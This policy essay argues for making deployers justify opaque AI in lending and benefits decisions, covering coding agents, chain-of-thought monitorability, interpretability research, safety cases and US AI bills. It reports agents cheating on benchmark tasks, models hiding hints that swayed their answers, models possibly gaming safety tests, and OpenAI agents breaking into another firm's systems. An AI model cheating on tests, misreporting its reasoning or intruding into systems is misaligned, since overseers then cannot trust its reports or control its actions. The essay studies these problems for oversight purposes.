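A regulator could publish code for several modern interpretable methods and require every deployer to run it. This would prevent deployers from comparing their opaque models with only the weakest interpretable ones, but the best interpretable model for a particular lender may need inputs or data repairs that the standard code doesn't include.

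Outside challengers could look for a better model, as Rudin's team did in FICO's competition. Loan files and criminal records are too sensitive to publish, so challengers would have to work on a secure computer or send in code for the regulator to run.

Someone other than the deployer should hold the test cases. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that preregistering an analysis isn't enough when a researcher can first run a language model privately as many times as she likes. A lender that already has the test cases could also try many comparisons and register the one it prefers. The regulator could instead have both sides submit their finished models now, then test them on next year's loans.

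Keeping the test cases secret also protects against lucky results. If a challenger tries 20 equally good models on the same cases, and each result has an independent standard error of 0.005, the highest scorer will on average look about 0.009 better than it is, which is nearly the whole margin. Both sides should therefore choose their finalists on other data and use the test cases only once.

Audits are most useful if auditors see everything the deployer tried. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting many reasonable analyses rather than one, and disclosing the instructions given to the AI analysts. An auditor with the full logs could see that a lender spent 500 hours on its opaque model and ten minutes on the comparator. But an auditor chosen and paid by the lender has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should appoint the auditor.

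A fine deters cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If a lender expects to gain $200,000 from a rigged comparison and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine must be more than $2 million. A lender that searched honestly for an interpretable model should not be fined just because someone later finds a better one, but it should have to review its choice and switch if the new model is good enough.

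### Have AI agents made the search cheap?

Computing time was already a small part of the cost of building an interpretable model. Rudin and colleagues needed 8.1 seconds to build a tree with seven endpoints on FICO's data, and 3.15 seconds to build a generalized additive model (GAM) with 11 inputs. Staff time costs more. Rudin and colleagues point out that people who build interpretable models invariably find problems in the data that they have to fix. They may also need several rounds of discussion with experts to agree on what "interpretable" should mean for the task.

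AI coding agents can now do much of the technical work. MLE-bench tests them on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a machine learning contest site. An older agent using OpenAI's o1-preview did well enough to earn a medal in 17 percent of them. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei, reports 70 percent, and *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76 percent with 48 hours per task.

The cost of running an agent ranges from less than a cent to hundreds of dollars per task. *ScienceFlow* spent between about half a cent and $4.45 per task on its language model, not counting hardware. In one competition with tabular data, the agent reached medal standard in 25 minutes for about a cent. In another, it spent 53 cents and won nothing. *Praxist* (2026) reports that running Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum thinking budget cost the equivalent of $38,370 for all 75 tasks, or about $510 each. Five of those tasks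 received no score after a screen for severe cheating, so even an expensive agent's work needs checking.

These agents aimed for accurate predictions rather than models that people can read. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) provide the most direct evidence on readable models. Their system prompts a cheap language model for one rule at a time. An ordinary program tests each rule on all the training cases, then picks new examples for the language model, favouring cases that the existing rules get wrong. They tested the system on eight datasets, including COMPAS and FICO's. The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings. A run cost about 4 cents, while general coding agents mostly cost between 39 cents and $1.02.

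With 250 training cases, one version of the system was wrong 23.2 percent of the time, compared with 23.9 percent for a conventional rule learner. With 2,000 cases, the rule learner was wrong less often, 21.3 percent of the time compared with 22.2. The language model seems to help most when data is scarce, as it would be in a small hospital. Kumar and colleagues compared their system only with other interpretable methods, and they warn that good benchmark results don't make a model suitable for decisions about individuals.

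A quick search can also stop too early. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, now well behind the best, on four tasks from past competitions. Four of the models completed at least one task. They usually wrote their code in two minutes or less, while the human teams had been given three months. The best results roughly matched or beat the median team's. But in predicting very early births, the best language model had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.92 for the winning team. The human teams had extra data and feedback, which may explain some of that gap. Still, a deployer that accepted an agent's first attempt as its comparator could greatly underestimate what a better search would find.

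A lender or hospital can hardly call the search for an interpretable model too expensive when the technical part costs between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. The larger costs are now cleaning local records, testing whether people can use the model, and paying someone independent to hold the test cases. AI agents also make it cheaper to improve the opaque model, so a deployer should put the same effort into both models. Because a deployer can now run hundreds of comparisons almost for free, a regulator should ask to see all of them.

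## Could the rule apply to frontier AI models used as components?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. These models are far too complicated for anyone to follow, and their developers usually keep the parameters secret. A state agency that decides claims for disability benefits might use a frontier model to predict something from claimants' records, to find facts in doctors' letters for a simple formula to score, or to draft the whole decision. A justification rule fits the first use easily, but it needs a different comparator for the last.

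### Predicting from records

Suppose the agency gives longer awards to people who will probably still be unable to work in two years. It keeps a table of claimants' ages, diagnoses, past earnings and hospital stays. To use a language model, staff would turn each row into text ("The claimant is 54, has a spinal injury and has been in hospital twice") and ask for a prediction, perhaps including a few past claimants' records and outcomes as examples.

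The agency can easily create a comparator by training an EBM or a point score on the same table. Language models also tend to do worse than much smaller models on this kind of task. *Integrating Machine Learning Ensembles and Large Language Models for Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) found that a combination of five conventional models was right 95.8 percent of the time on heart disease records and that the language models did worse. The language models' results also varied a lot when the researchers repeated the same query, and taking a vote among the answers helped only a little. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites two clinical comparisons in which conventional models also did better, one on deaths from COVID-19 and one on a range of clinical predictions.

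The evidence is more favourable to language models on small tables. *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors* (2025) tested GPT-5 and several other models with only a few examples in the prompt, and found that they were clearly good at answering questions with a fixed set of answers but poor at predicting numbers. So a language model might help the agency answer a yes/no question about a rare disease when the agency has only a few dozen past cases, but it would be a bad choice for estimating how many months someone will be off work.

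These studies show that small models often beat large ones, but many of the small models are opaque too, so the finding doesn't fully answer the agency's question. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), boosted trees did much better than logistic regression, a linear model. At the best cut-off, the share of defaulters the trees flagged was 40 percentage points higher than the share of good borrowers they wrongly flagged, compared with 29 points for the linear model. An EBM might have closed some of the gap between the two models, but the study did not include one.

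The newest frontier models may predict better than those in the studies. They can also write and run code, so a capable one would probably respond to a table by training a small model. The agency can then keep the small model and stop using the large one. If it wants an opaque model for accuracy, a tabular foundation model is more promising. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM* (2026) studies hybrids of language models and classifiers for predicting credit default. A deployer who proposed a hybrid would have to show that it improves on the classifier alone and that it beats an interpretable model.

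The agency should also run the test on its own unpublished records. Frontier models learn from public text, which can include well-known datasets and their answers, so a good score on such a dataset may partly reflect memorization.

### Turning documents into features

Much of the evidence in a disability claim is in letters and scans, which an EBM can't read. The agency could have a frontier model answer fixed questions about each file and then add up points for the answers. Suppose the agency awards the benefit at 8 points or more. Rosa's file supports 4 points for being unable to walk more than 50 metres, 2 for needing help to dress, 2 for needing help to cook, and 1 for needing reminders to take medicine. She should get 9 points and qualify.

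Anyone can check that sum, but it is only as good as the answers. Suppose the language model overlooks each of these facts 3 percent of the time, independently of the others. If it misses only the reminders, Rosa still has 8 points. If it misses any of the other three, she drops to 7 or fewer and the agency refuses her. The chance of that is

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7 percent,

ignoring the possibility that the model also invents a fact in her favour. Someone with 20 points would hardly ever lose the benefit this way. An accuracy of 97 percent per answer therefore doesn't tell the agency how many decisions will be wrong, because that depends on how many claimants are close to the pass mark. Real errors also tend to cluster. If the model struggles with one clinic's abbreviations, it may get several answers wrong for each of that clinic's patients.

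The point formula needs no justification, but the agency has to justify using an opaque model to read the files. Rudin and colleagues accept opaque models for some tasks whose results a person can check and correct, and reading a letter can meet that condition. If the decision lists every question with its answer and any supporting passage, Rosa can see that the model answered "no" to the question about dressing and point to the line it missed in her doctor's letter, without knowing how the network read the letter. The list has to include the "no" answers because the model can't quote a passage it overlooked.

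This works only if every question is about a fact that people can check. If the model rates "overall severity" from 1 to 10 and the formula gives that rating most of the weight, the network is again making the decision, and Rosa learns very little from the readable sum.

The language model should be compared with another way of getting the same facts. A one-page tick-box form for doctors might make the model unnecessary. If the alternative is a clerk who reads the letters, the agency could reasonably use an opaque model that is nearly as accurate and much faster, because no one can follow each step of a clerk's reading either. If clerks and model both turn out to be wrong 3 percent of the time, the agency would still need about 2,240 answers from each to show that the model is less than one percentage point worse.

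### Drafting the decision

The agency might go further and have the model read the file, apply the rules and draft a letter that grants or refuses the benefit, for a caseworker to sign. No interpretable model can do this. A strict performance test then gives an absurd result, because an opaque model would always pass if there were no interpretable model to compare it with. A rule that required interpretable models would forbid the use altogether. The sensible comparator is a caseworker working alone, or a simpler process.

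A simpler process is to base the decision on the point score and use a language model only to put the result into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* tested something similar on 500 loan cases, half of which the credit model had predicted wrongly. Whenever the language models' output was in the required format, it kept the ranking they had been given to explain. This suggests that the reasons in Rosa's letter could come from the sum and not from the language model, though it doesn't guarantee that every sentence in a letter is true.

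Some claims need more judgment than a score allows, for instance when two doctors disagree. For these, the agency should compare caseworkers who use drafts with caseworkers who don't. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 4 percent of valid claims on their own, and would wrongly refuse 6 percent if they accepted every draft from the model. If they catch half of the bad drafts, wrong refusals fall to 3 percent. If they catch only a fifth, wrong refusals rise to 4.8 percent. The agency can't tell which will happen by testing the model alone.

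### Do a model's written reasons count as interpretability?

The reasons in the draft letter may differ from what led the network to the refusal, because the letter is itself an output of the network. The same is true of the chain of thought, the reasoning that many frontier models write out before they answer. Neither text is equivalent to the explanation an interpretable model provides, though either may look like one.

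Researchers test for this by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* also found that when language models assessed loans, their accounts of which facts mattered often disagreed with SHAP's attributions. SHAP can itself mislead, so the planted hints are better evidence.

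Those models are old now, but their successors may be harder to check. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI says the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how far people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

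*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for using a chain of thought to catch bad behaviour:

1. The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
2. It is in readable human language.
3. It is faithful.
4. The monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading it reveals more than watching the model's actions alone.

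The first condition is a problem for the benefits agency. A model that solves a hard problem may need to write down intermediate steps, so the text probably contains some of the calculation. But refusing a routine claim may be so easy that the model doesn't need to write anything down, and its stated reasoning could then have little to do with the result.

The agency may not be able to see the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic can return the raw chain of thought to customers, whereas OpenAI provides only summaries. Google shows the full text in its own console but gives customers' software only a cryptographic signature. An agency that wanted to keep the reasoning for appeals would have to choose a vendor that provides it.

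The letter's reasons can still be useful. If Rosa's letter states that she can walk 200 metres and cites a report from her physiotherapist, she can check the report and the rule, regardless of what made the network refuse her. This is close to Buijsman's view that people must be able to explain the decision but not necessarily the model. But a model can write a plausible reason for a refusal it reached on other grounds, such as the claimant's name or postcode. A single letter won't reveal this, but the agency could look for it by rerunning a few thousand files with only the name changed and counting how often the decision changes.

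Developers could also make a model's reasoning harder to read through their choice of architecture. Some experimental models reason in a latent space, passing lists of numbers instead of words from one step to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that such designs limit how much of a model's thinking people can see, even if nobody trains the model to hide anything. It proposes that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to build and release a model. Under this proposal, a developer would in effect have to justify adopting a latent design.

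This is a justification rule for frontier models, and the developer, unlike the agency, has an obvious baseline. It can train a version that reasons in words, using the same data and computing power, and measure how much better the unreadable version performs. Neither version would be interpretable in Rudin's sense, so the test would compare a more opaque model with a less opaque one.

### What researchers can see inside a language model

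Interpretability researchers try to understand the network itself, and they disagree about how far they have got. A network consists of millions of simple units called neurons. Researchers long thought that most neurons responded to jumbles of unrelated things, like the famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. He looked separately at the positive and negative side, or pole, of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B. By his preliminary estimate, about 90 percent of the poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, researchers had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

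He calls this a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings.

Even if Cammarata is right, the agency couldn't explain a refusal this way. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2 to 4 percent of the poles is still 65,000 to 130,000. The number of neurons behind each word is also growing. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent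 in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person might understand any one of these neurons and still be unable to follow all of them through a 300-word letter.

Two leading laboratories have turned away from complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical work. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One result, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. Such tools now help Anthropic monitor its models in use, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also developer's tools, so Rosa couldn't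 use them, and their descriptions are post-hoc explanations that may be wrong.

### Language models that are readable by design

Some researchers build language models so that people can read at least part of the calculation. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues describe a model that gives each word several fixed vectors, which roughly correspond to the word's senses, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. People can inspect and edit the vectors. But an ordinary opaque network computes the weights, so nobody can follow why one sense counted more than another in a given sentence. The model had 170 million parameters and only matched GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million.

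In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI set most of a network's connections to zero during training. They could then trace complete mechanisms for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. However, these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability.

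*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), describes a model closer to what the agency needs. To classify a text, the model first scores it on named concepts and then combines the scores in a simple formula. Like Rosa's points, this arrangement has a weakness, because an opaque network still determines whether a concept applies.

None of these designs can replace a frontier model for drafting decisions. If one ever performs nearly as well, the agency would have an interpretable model to compare against for this use too. Any permission to use an opaque model for drafting should therefore expire unless the agency renews it.

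### From opacity to risk

If no interpretable model can do the job, the law can still require someone to prove that the risk is acceptable. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI. The developer specifies which outcomes would be unacceptable and works out how the system could cause them. The developer can then argue that the system is unable to cause such an outcome, that control measures would stop it, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for future systems, that credible AI advisers judge the system safe.

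Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose requiring anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk system to show that its risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator, an approach they call *Affirmative Safety*. They would accept evidence about the model's behaviour, internals and training, and about the organisation, such as its security and emergency plans. Interpretability would be one kind of evidence among several, so a developer who can't read the network could still qualify, but would have to make up for it with other evidence.

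The benefits agency could write a modest safety case of its own. It might mainly argue that using the model's drafts does not raise the share of valid claims the agency refuses. It would need results from a trial with caseworkers, separate results for groups such as people with mental illness, and a plan for returning to manual decisions if the model changes or fails. The agency can collect this evidence because wrong refusals are common enough to count. Developers have a much harder task, because their safety cases are mostly about proving that a frontier model will not cause a rare catastrophe.

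### A safety case meets an outside reader

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing such arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They wrote the report partly as practice for later obligations under the company's own safety policy.

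Anthropic's later and more elaborate *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers don't want, into eight claims. These correspond quite well to Clymer and colleagues' arguments. The first, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The next three are about trustworthiness, for instance that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The fifth and sixth are that safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models did misbehave.

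METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

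Whether Anthropic met its burden therefore depends on the standard of proof. It probably did if it had to show only that low risk was more likely than not, but it didn't if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence. The reviewers' reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable, so a regulator who accepted the case in August could not assume that the same argument would work for the next model.

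The review was not a very demanding test, since Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text but did neither. METR had much more access to the company's private data when it reviewed another section of the report, on the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. So reviewers with good access can agree with a developer's overall conclusion and still dispute an important detail.

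Some observers think it is too early to treat such reports as proof. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only mean that a model learned in training to game the tests. Cotra concludes that talk of auditing and verifying safety cases is premature. This uncertainty is a good reason to publish the evidence and let outsiders argue about it, and also a reason to be strict about the burden of proof, because whoever carries the burden will often lose when the evidence is this uncertain.

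### Who must prove what in the United States

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. According to The Information, in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence a developer needs. An agency that relied on one of Anthropic's withdrawn models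 would have lost access to it for almost three weeks.

Congress is considering three main AI bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ in who would probably lose if the evidence about a model's safety were inconclusive.

| Proposal | Before release | Who would probably lose on inconclusive evidence |
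|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve the model, and independent organisations verify its safety | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company test the model against binding standards | The developer on the standards; the government if it wants to block a model that meets them |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate the model, without binding federal safety standards | The government |

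The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended, and would let the government require "meaningful human oversight" of the development of new models. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

All three bills are about whether a model is dangerous. Federal approval of a model would not show that a benefits agency needs an opaque one, just as the FDA's approval of a drug doesn't show that a particular patient should take it. The EU's AI Act does treat decisions about public benefits as high-risk, but most of its requirements for them don't apply until December 2027.

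### Would a strict rule amount to a ban?

Critics can fairly object that if the rule required an interpretable model for every high-stakes use, it would ban frontier models from work that no interpretable model can do. The losses could be large. Suppose using a frontier model for drafting cut the average wait for a benefits decision from six months to two. Ten thousand people with valid claims, some of whom have no other income, would receive their benefits an average of four months sooner. They might well prefer a quick decision from an opaque system to a slow one from a person whose thinking they can't follow either.

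But the lack of an interpretable alternative doesn't justify a high-stakes use. European chemical law requires an applicant to show both that no suitable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the risks. An agency that can't find an interpretable model for drafting has met only the first condition, and may not have met even that if it could hire more caseworkers. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) opposes gains in capability that make AI harder to scrutinise, because people can't hold anyone to account for what they can't monitor. Recent incidents support this concern, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's computer systems. A benefits model that only drafts letters has far fewer opportunities to do damage, but the agency is still accountable for every refusal it signs.

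The agency could get much of the benefit with less risk by treating grants and refusals differently. A mistaken grant costs public money, but a mistaken refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent. Suppose 60 of every 100 claims are clearly valid. The model could draft those approvals and send the other 40 claims to caseworkers without a draft. If approvals took almost no staff time, caseworkers would have two and a half times as long for each remaining claim. A caseworker would also decide every refusal and give her own reasons for it.

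A weakness of this arrangement is that caseworkers would know the model had approved none of the claims they review, and might hold that against the claimants. To test for this, the agency could mix in some unmarked claims that the model would have approved and check how many the caseworkers refuse.
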